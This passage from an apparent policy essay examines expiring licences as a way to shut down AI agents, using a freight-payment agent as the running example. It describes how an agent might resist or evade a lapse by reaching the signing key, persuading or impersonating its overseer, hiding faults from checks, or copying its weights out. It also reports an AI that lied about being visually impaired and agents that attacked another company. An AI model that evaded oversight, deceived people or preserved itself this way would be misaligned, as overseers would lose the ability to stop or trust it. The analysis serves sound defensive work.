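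An expiring licence also weakens the argument from the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human switching the robot off from a lightning strike doing so, because only the human's decision gives the robot information. A licence can lapse because the issuer refused to renew it or because of a fault. Using the figures given earlier for the freight company, about two in three lapses would be false suspensions with a 9.4-hour term, and 95% would be with a one-hour term. An agent that would respect a human's refusal has much less reason to respect a network fault, and might look for ways to protect itself from all lapses. The issuer could reduce this problem by sending a signed refusal, with reasons, whenever it deliberately withholds renewal.

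Some researchers would rather change what the AI wants. In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and argue that it wouldn't need to manipulate people into stopping it. An expiring licence seems to help, because the AI could reach its goal harmlessly by waiting for the term to end. But it would have little reason to work in the meantime. Conitzer suggests promising to shut the AI down if it does a reasonable job, which would mean renewing its licence until it had done so.

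Others have tried to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simple agents collect coins on a grid. In his example, a button extends the game from two steps to five, much as a renewal would. A standard agent presses it and collects both coins, but an agent trained to have no preference presses it only about half the time, even if the extra steps would bring a far larger reward. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax". The freight company could avoid some of this loss by making renewal the engineer's job, so that the agent's indifference wouldn't matter. But experiments with simple agents on a small grid are weak evidence of how an AI that pays hauliers would behave.

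### Reaching the key

An agent that can use the issuer's signing key can sign its own certificates without anyone's approval. It may not need the key if it can change the renewal process, for example by editing the issuer's list of approved software.

The usual safeguard is for the issuer to keep its key in hardware that neither the agent nor the company running it can reach, and to require several people in different organisations to approve any change to the rules. These measures are already good practice against dishonest employees, and there is no reason to expect them to fail against every AI.

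This works only if the separation is real. The earlier calculation, which put the risk of theft at one in 100,000 when three of five key-holders had to sign, assumed that thefts were independent. They are not independent if all five key-holders use the same AI model to write software and look after their servers. A company might also keep an agent away from the key at first, then ask it a year later to fix the renewal service.

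Agents have already gone beyond what their operators authorised. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that a large group of its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face the month before. That is evidence that agents can break through limits, but it doesn't show that any of them wanted to stay switched on.

Soares and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that an AI with a reason to get around a restriction will search for ways its designers didn't think of, and that designers shouldn't build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They would prefer an AI that never runs the search. Such an AI would be better, but until somebody can build one reliably, a separate key is a reasonable safeguard.

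### Persuading the person who signs

Even if the agent can't reach the key, it could still influence the engineer who decides whether to use it. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

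In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that usually lasted about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They talked to either an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
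|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

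When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words almost instantly, it lost its lead and did as well as the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

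In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would matter in an election campaign, but it is little reassurance here, because the engineer's signature takes effect the day she gives it. An agent whose authorisation is renewed daily could also try again every day.

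Still, a 13-point shift in opinion doesn't mean a 13% chance of a wrong signature. The result closest to a decision is that 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But the participants had no duty to resist and no records to consult, whereas the engineer can phone the haulier. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, so the experiments measure what it can do if it tries, but not how often an agent would try.

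As a safeguard, the engineer could decide from the bank's records and her own phone calls instead of talking with the agent. If she needed an explanation, the agent could send one short message. Even a short message could persuade her, since the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The agent also does the work she is judging, so it can do the visible parts well. She may not even need persuading, because, as Conitzer points out, people may want to keep an AI running because they benefit from it.

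The agent could also bypass the engineer by impersonating her. In a case Thornley cites, an AI agent claimed to have a visual impairment to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The company could require the engineer to touch a physical security key for each renewal. A touch would prove that somebody touched the key, but not that the engineer understood what she was approving.

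### When approval becomes a habit

On the earlier figures, the freight agent develops a serious fault about once every two years. If the engineer renews it daily, about one renewal in 730 will be the first chance to catch a new fault. She could sign without looking and be right 99.9% of the time, which encourages habit even more than the button that drowsy train drivers press. After a few hundred renewals, her chance of missing a fault may be close to her chance of signing without looking.

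One remedy is to plant faults. If the company added a fake payment to the records once a week, the engineer would see a fault in about one renewal in seven, and the company could count how many she caught. Twenty weeks of this would give a rough estimate of her miss rate. If she missed eight of the 20 fake payments, the best estimate would be 40%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

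The company would plant faults it had already thought of. An agent hiding something would choose what to hide, so the engineer's score on fake payments probably overstates her chance of catching it.

The company could instead give the job to another AI, which could read every payment and wouldn't get bored. Suppose the AI and the engineer each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%, but if they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. Shared mistakes are most likely when the approving AI uses the same model as the agent, because a hidden instruction in an invoice could mislead both.

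Using a model from a different developer should help, though models trained on similar text may miss some of the same problems. Someone also has to renew the approving AI's authorisation. If a third AI does this, it will need renewing too, so at some point a person has to look at the payments.

### Copies that never ask

None of these safeguards affects a copy that never asks for renewal. Soares and colleagues worried about an AI that built new agents without shutdown buttons, and Thornley about one that copied itself to new servers. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this by separating the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which requires any subagents to have stopped too. Otherwise an agent could accept every refusal of renewal while another agent carried on its work.

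The main safeguard is to make the weights hard to move. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and the data centre allows only ten gigabytes a day to leave. Copying them out would take 100 days. If the engineer checked the agent before renewing it each day, and each check had an independent 10% chance of revealing the copying, the agent would have about a one in 38,000 chance of finishing undetected. But if her checks didn't cover outgoing data, the agent would finish every time.

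The limit doesn't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a disk. It also can't help with models whose developers publish the weights, because copies of those exist outside any licensing scheme from the first day.

Expiring credentials provide a second barrier. A copy on an unlicensed machine can run, but it lacks the original's private key, so a bank should refuse it. It would be limited to services that don't check credentials and to accounts somebody opened for it. A copy with few accounts may be much less dangerous than the original, at least until it finds a person willing to help.

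### The argument on LessWrong

One critic commenting on *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* wrote that a dead man's switch would be better than nothing, but that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could easily subvert it. Another made the objection described earlier, that anyone able to rule out copying had probably already solved alignment.

The post's author conceded the point about superintelligence but replied that the switch is meant for its "progenitors", the earlier and weaker systems that would lead to it. In the author's view, these can be controlled even if aligning a superintelligence is impossible. Current AI can't hide all its deception, so a switch would probably fire before anybody deployed a superintelligence that could.

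The critics are right that a switch can't be the only safeguard and that it will fail against a sufficiently capable AI. They haven't shown that it is redundant until AIs become that capable. In objecting that the AI could be copied, they expect a guarantee that no security measure provides. A limit on outgoing data could delay copying by three months, and during that time refusing renewal would still stop the AI.

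The author is right that weaker systems are worth controlling, but the reply assumes that these systems will give a warning and that people will act on it. Conitzer states similar assumptions for his own shutdown device, namely that developers will test a somewhat weaker AI that sets off the device before they build a dangerous one, and that they will then stop building stronger ones. A large jump in ability between two models would break the first assumption, and commercial pressure could break the second.

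Current AI can't hide all its deception, but to get another term, an AI only has to hide what this check looks for. The reply therefore fails long before superintelligence, as soon as an AI can misbehave and still pass the check.

How capable the AI has to be depends on the check. If the issuer looks only at keys and software hashes, the AI needs no special ability. The freight agent paid a thief and still kept its credential. If the engineer relies on a written conversation with the agent, the AI needs to be very persuasive, and the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested already are. Tests of behaviour are in between, because recent models recognise some of them. The reply is strongest where the engineer phones hauliers about payments she has picked at random and the weights are hard to move. To beat that arrangement, an AI would have to falsify what the hauliers tell her, break the data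 centre's security, or find a person to do one of these for it.

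## What happens when an AI system is suspended?

If the checks work and the issuer refuses the next renewal, the agent stops in the middle of its task. Stopping a train is usually safe, but leaving a computer task half-finished may not be. According to RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system and bring it to a "safe state". It isn't obvious what that state would be for an agent that moves money.

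### A payment run that stops halfway

The freight agent starts a run of 200 payments on Friday afternoon. For each one, it sends an instruction to the bank, waits for a reply and marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger. At 15:00, after 120 instructions, its payment token expires and isn't replaced.

| Part of the run | State at 15:00 | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 payments | Finished: the bank has sent the money | Ask for it back if a payment was wrong; the haulier may refuse |
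| 29 payments | Pending: the bank will send them at 17:00 | Cancel them before then |
| 1 payment | Unknown: the session closed before the bank replied | Ask the bank |
| 80 payments | Not started | Pay them by hand, or leave them until Monday |
| 119 ledger entries | Reversible | Correct any that turn out to be wrong |
| The agent's working notes | Lost if the program has closed without saving them | Repeat the work |

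If nobody knows whether payment 120 went through, restarting the run there may make the bank pay that haulier twice, while restarting at 121 may leave the haulier unpaid. The usual remedy is to put a unique reference on every instruction, so that the bank pays only once even if it receives the same instruction again. The company has to arrange this with the bank beforehand.

Whether to cancel the 29 pending payments depends on why the token lapsed. If a network fault blocked the renewal, the payments are probably fine, and cancelling them would leave 29 hauliers unpaid over the weekend. If the issuer refused because the agent had started paying a thief, someone has two hours to cancel them. Gulf News also warns against restarting a system before staff have checked its unfinished transactions, because the original problem could continue.

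Databases handle interruptions better. If the agent were moving customer records to a new format, it could make all the changes in one transaction, so either every change takes effect or none does. If the agent is stopped partway, the database discards the unfinished work. But engineers often split a large migration into batches, and a stop between batches leaves some records in the old format and some in the new. Programs that expect only one format may then fail, so the half-migrated database can be worse than either the old or the new one.

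Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* cites research by Rubrik Zero Labs in which 88% of security leaders wanted an "undo button" to reverse agents' actions but had little confidence in what they already had. Such a button could restore the ledger, but it couldn't force a haulier to return a payment.

### Extra time to finish

A grace period lets a system keep working for a while after its term ends. Thirty minutes might be enough for the system to finish its run, and would also prevent many false suspensions. If network faults lasted ten minutes on average, and their lengths followed the usual exponential distribution, 95% would end within the half-hour.

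The drawback is that a faulty system gets the same half-hour. If it keeps all its powers during the grace period and every renewal catches the fault, mean exposure rises from L/2 to L/2 + G, where G is the length of the grace period. With a 24-hour term, exposure rises from 12 hours to 12.5, which hardly matters. With a five-minute token, it rises from 2.5 minutes to 32.5, which removes most of the benefit of the short term.

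The time left on a certificate after renewal fails may be more dangerous than a longer term if the agent knows that its permission won't come back. A patient agent loses its reason to behave well once renewal has failed for good. A badly behaved agent could use the remaining time to send as many payments as it can, start sub-agents or leave instructions in its memory for whatever replaces it.

OpenAI's procedures include a similar delay. Gulf News reports that, for its most severe monitoring alerts, the company says it should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This works like a dead man's switch, since the pause should follow even if nobody answers the page, but the suspect activity can apparently continue in the meantime. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31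 members of Congress it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. That could remove the delay, but it could also mean that nobody is there to recognise a false alarm.

A safer grace period would allow the agent only to clean up. In the payment run, it could ask the bank about the unknown payment and save its notes, but it couldn't send new payments, start sub-agents or request other credentials. An ordinary program with a fixed list of steps could do the cleanup instead, which seems even better if the agent is the suspected problem.

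The length of the grace period could also depend on the reason for the lapse. A signed refusal from the issuer would stop the agent at once, while silence, which might result from a network fault, would start the grace period. A faulty agent would then have a reason to block the refusal, but this would only delay the stop until the grace period ended.

### Reduced powers, people and weaker models

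A company can also take away some of the agent's powers before stopping it completely. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends emergency procedures that can return a system to a stable version, disable some of its functions or put it into a safe mode. The freight agent might still read invoices and prepare payments, but a clerk would have to send them. The agent could still leak the hauliers' bank details, or prepare a payment to a thief, which the clerk might send without checking. Because the work continues, people may also be slow to find out why the renewal failed.

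Handing the whole job to people avoids relying on the suspect agent, but they have to know when to take over. AWS suggests fixed triggers, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that operators don't have to decide under pressure. It also recommends talking through the manual procedure every quarter and carrying it out in a test environment twice a year.

People may no longer be able to do the work. If a clerk needs six minutes for each invoice, 200 invoices take 20 hours, so the company would need three clerks to finish in a day what one agent had been doing, and it may have let those clerks go. *Proving Human Fallback Before AI Runs the System* describes a more serious version in hospitals that use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal results. If the tools go offline and clinicians haven't kept up their manual skills, care slows down when delay is most dangerous. Regular practice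 probably helps prevent this, but a written procedure doesn't help much.

Another option, sometimes called "safe fallback", is to replace a suspended model with a weaker one that people have more reason to trust. The provider would send customers' requests to an older model until it had fixed the new one. Somebody would need to test the replacement in advance, because an older model may need different instructions to do the same job.

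A weaker replacement model isn't necessarily safer. Going back to the less resistant model would let through about 18 times as many hidden instructions, based on the OpenAI test figures given earlier. An attacker who knew this might trigger a suspension so as to face the older model. Somebody would also have to clear the agent's memory before the replacement used it.

Switching to another model can also defeat the suspension. In ITPro, Gary Barlet of Illumio advised companies to avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider and to look for alternative models, which is sensible for keeping a business running. But if the agent's harness switches models automatically, a faulty agent carries on after its original model's licence has lapsed. Somebody outside the agent should therefore have to authorise the switch, after finding out whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it.

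### Cutting the network as well as the process

Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. According to Gulf News, the advice says emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the infrastructure that runs their models.

If the freight company cuts the link to the model, the harness can't get another plan from it, but a script that the agent has already started can keep running. If the company cuts the server's network access, the script can't reach the bank either. Neither cut affects the 29 payments already at the bank, so the company has to keep a separate connection that its staff can use to cancel them when the server is offline.

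The NCSC's other recommendations make these cuts easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model separate where possible. It also advises blocking network connections by default and allowing only those the agent needs. DIGIT describes a four-level scale, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no external network access and a locally hosted model at the top. The freight agent couldn't work at the top level because it has to reach the bank, but it doesn't need the rest of the internet.

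Security companies have started to sell similar combinations. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product launched in November 2026 that ends an agent's program, prevents it from restarting and cuts its access to the company's network. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objected that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

Cutting a data centre's grid power may not stop an AI system running there. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which on-site backup generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A plan to stop an AI by cutting the power therefore has to include the generators.

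### How much should stop?

A broader shutdown is more likely to stop a faulty system, but also to disrupt everyone else. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrast disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. They advise using the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. Blocking an internet address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination between the organisations that control them.

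An order to suspend an AI system for some users can make it unavailable to everyone. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US order to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in effect shut the models down globally, because the company couldn't verify users' nationality at scale.

CSET's advice is harder to follow with an expiring licence. A person using a kill switch can choose what to stop after seeing the problem, whereas a lapsed licence stops whatever it covers. The issuer has to set that scope when writing the licence, before anyone knows what will go wrong, which favours narrow licences. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert recommends dividing agents into small groups and giving each agent workload its own identity.

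Suppose the freight company has 20 agents. If they share a credential, one failed renewal stops all of them. If each has its own, 20 times as many renewals can fail, but each failure stops only one agent, and the other 19 can take over its work. The average number of stopped agents is the same, but the disruption should be much smaller. This advantage disappears if all 20 credentials expire in the same minute and depend on the same issuer.

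### The temptation to loosen the safeguard

False suspensions give operators a reason to ask for longer terms. With the 9.4-hour term calculated earlier, the freight company would have about one false suspension a year. A one-week term would reduce that to one every 19 years, but faults would last longer. The company would notice the improvement first. In this example, it has a 61% chance of going a whole year without a serious fault, and during that year the longer term would look like a success.

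Evidence from operators of older systems suggests this pressure is real. Sydney's train drivers wedged their pedals down, and Mozilla had turned off a related certificate check after an earlier incident. Web certificates are a counterexample, since their maximum lifetime has kept falling despite some very public outages. But site owners don't set that limit, and software has made renewal much less work for them.

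A company could allow temporary bypasses if each had its own expiry date and left a record. American railways do something similar when they let a train with a broken alerter run to its next terminal. A bypass without an expiry date is likely to stay in place, because the system keeps running and nothing reminds people that the bypass is there.

### Stand-down drills

An organisation has to try a suspension to find out whether it works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. It argues that the drill must take place while agents are working as a team. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages on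 an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The more agents there are, the harder it is to stop them all. If each of 1,200 agents had a 99.9% chance of stopping when told to, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one carried on would be 70%. A test of a single agent would almost certainly miss the problem.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky describes a drill for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notification and an account update that wait in a queue, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky also wants the agent's credential to expire at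 a set time and any delegated task to inherit the same limits.

The freight company could run this drill against a copy of the bank's system with no real money in it. It should look for late payments in the bank's records, because the agent's dashboard may be wrong. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main interface acknowledges a stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The company should also keep watching until the longest queue has emptied, because in the payment run a check at 15:05 would miss any problem with payments due at 17:00.

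In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

Few drill results have been published, and neither Tsipursky nor Homeland Security News Wire gives any. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a control that breaks repetitive loops, but these were one blogger's experiments, not a drill on a working company's agents. The Cloud Security Alliance article comes closer, reporting that several security chiefs had tested a kill switch and found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately and needed a series of steps to isolate them. It doesn't give the number of tests or the time each stop took, so readers can't calculate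 a failure rate from it.

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. The institute was running the evaluation itself, so a company that first had to find the agent would probably take longer to stop it.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a GPT-4-era proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would extend drills to the whole industry by requiring all advanced AI services to shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that didn't comply. ControlAI compares this to the hourly test messages on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Most users would lose little from ten minutes of downtime a year, and the drills would reveal, before an emergency, which hospitals and banks had no fallback.

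A five-minute drill would be too short to test expiry, however. If the drill consisted of withholding renewals, a system with a day-long licence would keep running throughout, and so would an agent with a five-minute token and a 30-minute grace period. The drill would have to last longer than the remaining term and the grace period combined. For licences that last for days, as Petrie suggests for chips, a company would have to withhold renewals for days, so it would probably want to test a few machines at a time.

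## Who should hold the power to renew?

Whoever signs the renewals can stop an AI system by doing nothing. At the freight company, this is the duty engineer, but it could also be the company that made the model, an outside auditor or a government. Each would tend to make different mistakes, because each would suffer the consequences of different mistakes.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the engineer isn't sure the agent is healthy when it comes up for renewal. By the earlier figures, refusing to renew a healthy agent costs $50,000, and renewing a faulty one for another 9.4 hours does about $188,000 of harm. If she counts everybody's losses, she should refuse when the chance of a fault is above 50,000/(50,000 + 188,000), or about 21%.

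But the company may not bear all the harm. If the agent leaks hauliers' bank details, for example, the hauliers lose the money. A government official has the opposite bias, since people will blame her for a disaster but she loses little when lorries stand idle. The shares in the table are invented.

| Who decides | Cost they feel from a needless stop | Harm they feel from a faulty term | Refuses when the chance of a fault is above |
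|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every loss | $50,000 | $188,000 | 21% |
| The operator, bearing a quarter of the harm | $50,000 | $47,000 | 52% |
| An official, feeling a tenth of the cost of a stop | $5,000 | $188,000 | 2.6% |

The official could also renew too readily, for instance if her minister wants the country's AI companies to beat foreign ones.

The developer knows the model best and can see faults that appear across many customers. But it earns money as long as the agent runs, and refusing to renew for every customer after one bad incident might cost it most of its income. It could also abuse the power by raising its price just before a renewal or refusing a customer that had become a competitor.

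An auditor has less to gain from any one agent, unless the company it checks pays its fees, in which case refusing a renewal may lose it the client. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensing should keep out incompetent auditors, but the conflict of interest would remain unless somebody other than the company chose and paid the auditors.

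Any party that holds the power to renew could use it for blackmail. Someone with a kill switch can also make threats, but carrying one out means giving an order that other people can see. Someone who controls renewals can carry out a threat by delaying, while claiming to be still reviewing the file. Requiring them to either renew or give signed reasons for refusing by a deadline would make this harder.

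The candidates also differ in what happens if they disappear. If the freight company collapses, its agent should stop, because nobody is responsible for it any more. If the developer goes bankrupt, every customer's agent stops, including those that are working properly. If an auditor closes, its clients would need to find another within one term. Governments rarely disappear, but their offices can close temporarily. The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, much longer than the licences Petrie suggests for chips, so the licensing staff would have to be exempt from shutdowns.

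### Three signatures out of five

Sharing the power reduces most of these problems. Suppose the freight company, the developer, an auditor, a regulator and the company's bank each hold a key, and the agent's weekly authorisation needs signatures from any three. The issuer's software stores all five public keys and counts the valid signatures. Alternatively, each party can hold a share of a single key. Any three can use a threshold signature scheme to produce one ordinary signature without assembling the whole key.

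One week, the agent is paying a haulier that doesn't exist. The bank and the regulator notice and refuse to sign. But the company is busy, the developer finds nothing wrong with its model, and the auditor relies on the company's own records. All three sign, and this wrongful renewal gives the faulty agent another week.

A month later, the company has fixed the agent, but the regulator's office is closed, the auditor has missed the request, and the developer is holding out for a higher price. Only the company and the bank sign the renewal, so the agent stops even though it now works properly, which is a wrongful refusal.

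To compare the rules, suppose each party signs for a faulty agent 20% of the time and fails to sign for a healthy one 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance of renewing a faulty agent | Chance of refusing a healthy one |
|---|---|---|
| One party acting alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |
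| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of five parties to approve each renewal catches more faults than relying on a single party, and it stops healthy agents less often. Requiring four of five would catch even more faults, but with weekly renewals it would stop a healthy agent about four times a year. That might be acceptable for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but probably not for one that books lorries.

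As with stolen keys, these figures assume that the parties' mistakes are independent. Suppose each party still signs for a faulty agent 20% of the time, but three-quarters of those mistakes come from a report that all five rely on. The chance of a wrongful renewal under the three-of-five rule then rises from 5.8% to about 15%. At least three of the five should do their own checks. Otherwise, the parties that rely on the report have enough signatures to renew without the others.

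Shared interests also weaken the safeguard. The company, the developer and an auditor whom the company pays all benefit if the agent keeps running, and together they hold three of the five signatures. If three are enough to renew, the group would be little stricter than the company alone. The simplest fix is for the regulator to choose and pay the auditor.

Requiring three of five parties to sign each renewal makes blackmail harder, because one party's refusal can't stop the agent if the other four are willing to sign. But if two are absent, each of the remaining three has a veto. If each party were independently unavailable 5% of the time, this would happen at about 2% of renewals, or roughly once a year with a weekly term.

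A rule of unanimity lets one person block a decision. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy asked the US Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

### The case for a government

People who want a public authority argue that private signers can't bind the companies that most need stopping. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, wants governments to build an "Off Switch". This would consist of the laws, technical controls and institutions that countries need to jointly restrict dangerous AI work, so that they could halt it if they chose to. A company or country that stops alone leaves its rivals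 free to continue.

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and two co-authors proposed a national registry for large AI models, partly so that governments would know which models exist. She has since proposed registering AI agents as well. If the law let businesses deal only with registered agents, a government could cut off an agent's access to them by letting its registration lapse. The registration would be close to an expiring credential, and businesses would have a legal reason to check it. A lapse wouldn't stop the agent from running or from dealing with people who ignore the law.

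Hadfield also wants governments to license and oversee private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies. These regulators might keep their expertise more up to date than a ministry could, but they would need protection from the same pressure that paid auditors face.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, whose main sponsor is California Democrat Ted Lieu, make a narrower argument. One of them points out, in a statement published by Lieu's office, that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

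### The case against

Kennedy also wants a law, but he would leave the switch with the companies. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). His proposal avoids concentrating power in the state, but it leaves the decision to the companies, which lose the most from a shutdown. Paul objected to the breadth of the mandate, which he thought could cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy rejected this as more delay.

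A government with this power could also use it for censorship. If people use AI to get their news and write their letters, an official who can withhold a model's licence has some control over the answers they get. She wouldn't need to ban anything, because a developer whose licence came up for renewal every week would learn to avoid answers that caused delays. The risk is much smaller if the official can withhold a licence only after a defined incident and has to publish her reasons.

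Computer Weekly quotes a critic, Marlin, who warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract criminals who wanted to steal it, forge an order or demand a ransom. This risk exists whoever holds the button. Expiring licences add another, because an attacker can stop a healthy system without stealing anything, by blocking its renewal messages. Marlin also argues that criminals can run open or foreign models that no US order can reach.

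Foreign rivals are the hardest problem. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who supports kill switches, opposes a general pause because "China's not going to stop". China would be unlikely to buy chips that an American official could let expire. The June 2026 US order about foreign users, described earlier, in effect shut down two Anthropic models everywhere, which gives other countries a concrete reason for distrust. An international group of five signers might help, but every government would want to know which three could switch off its data centres.

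Most of these objections apply more strongly to routine renewal than to emergency orders. A government that signs a licence every week has 52 chances a year to ask for a favour. This is a reason to leave routine renewals to a mixed group, with the government as one signer, and to give the government a separate power to order a stop after a serious incident.

### What current rules require

Almost all existing rules, and those before the US Congress, require a stop when one is ordered. The exception is a bill to pause AI development.

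| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What stops the system |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November | An order, from the government or within the company |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate version | Fast-track attempt blocked in September | A decision by the company |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed in September | A decision by the organisation where the agent runs |
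| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in July | An order from the commerce secretary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Referred to committees in both chambers | A default, for new development only |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In law, but not applicable until December 2027 at the earliest | A decision by the people overseeing the system |

The sponsor's draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to remain able to stop the model answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. Under a daily renewal rule, someone would have looked at the system about 15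 times by that deadline.

Under the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Inspectors could then check that the company had complied.

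So somebody has to detect the incident, and the order comes after the harm has started. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began during a test with an unreleased OpenAI model, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover that incident. OpenAI had disclosed the attack two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

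Under the draft, a company can ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. A stopped system therefore stays stopped by default. This is sensible in an emergency, but the draft sets no end date for an order, and the company's only other remedy is a federal appeals court. Abuse would be harder if each order expired after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh reasons.

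The draft might also raise concerns about censorship. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identified as risking a violation of the law or of the company's terms of service. After an incident, an order could include such suspensions if they were proportionate to the incident, but breaking a company's terms of service is a low bar for government action.

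Two provisions weaken enforcement. First, a technical defect that breaks the shutdown mechanism doesn't count as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it, which is far longer than American railways get to repair a broken alerter. Second, the largest fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might prefer to pay the fine, although the government could also take it to court.

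Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. According to ITPro, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a second AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, and it is also pending.

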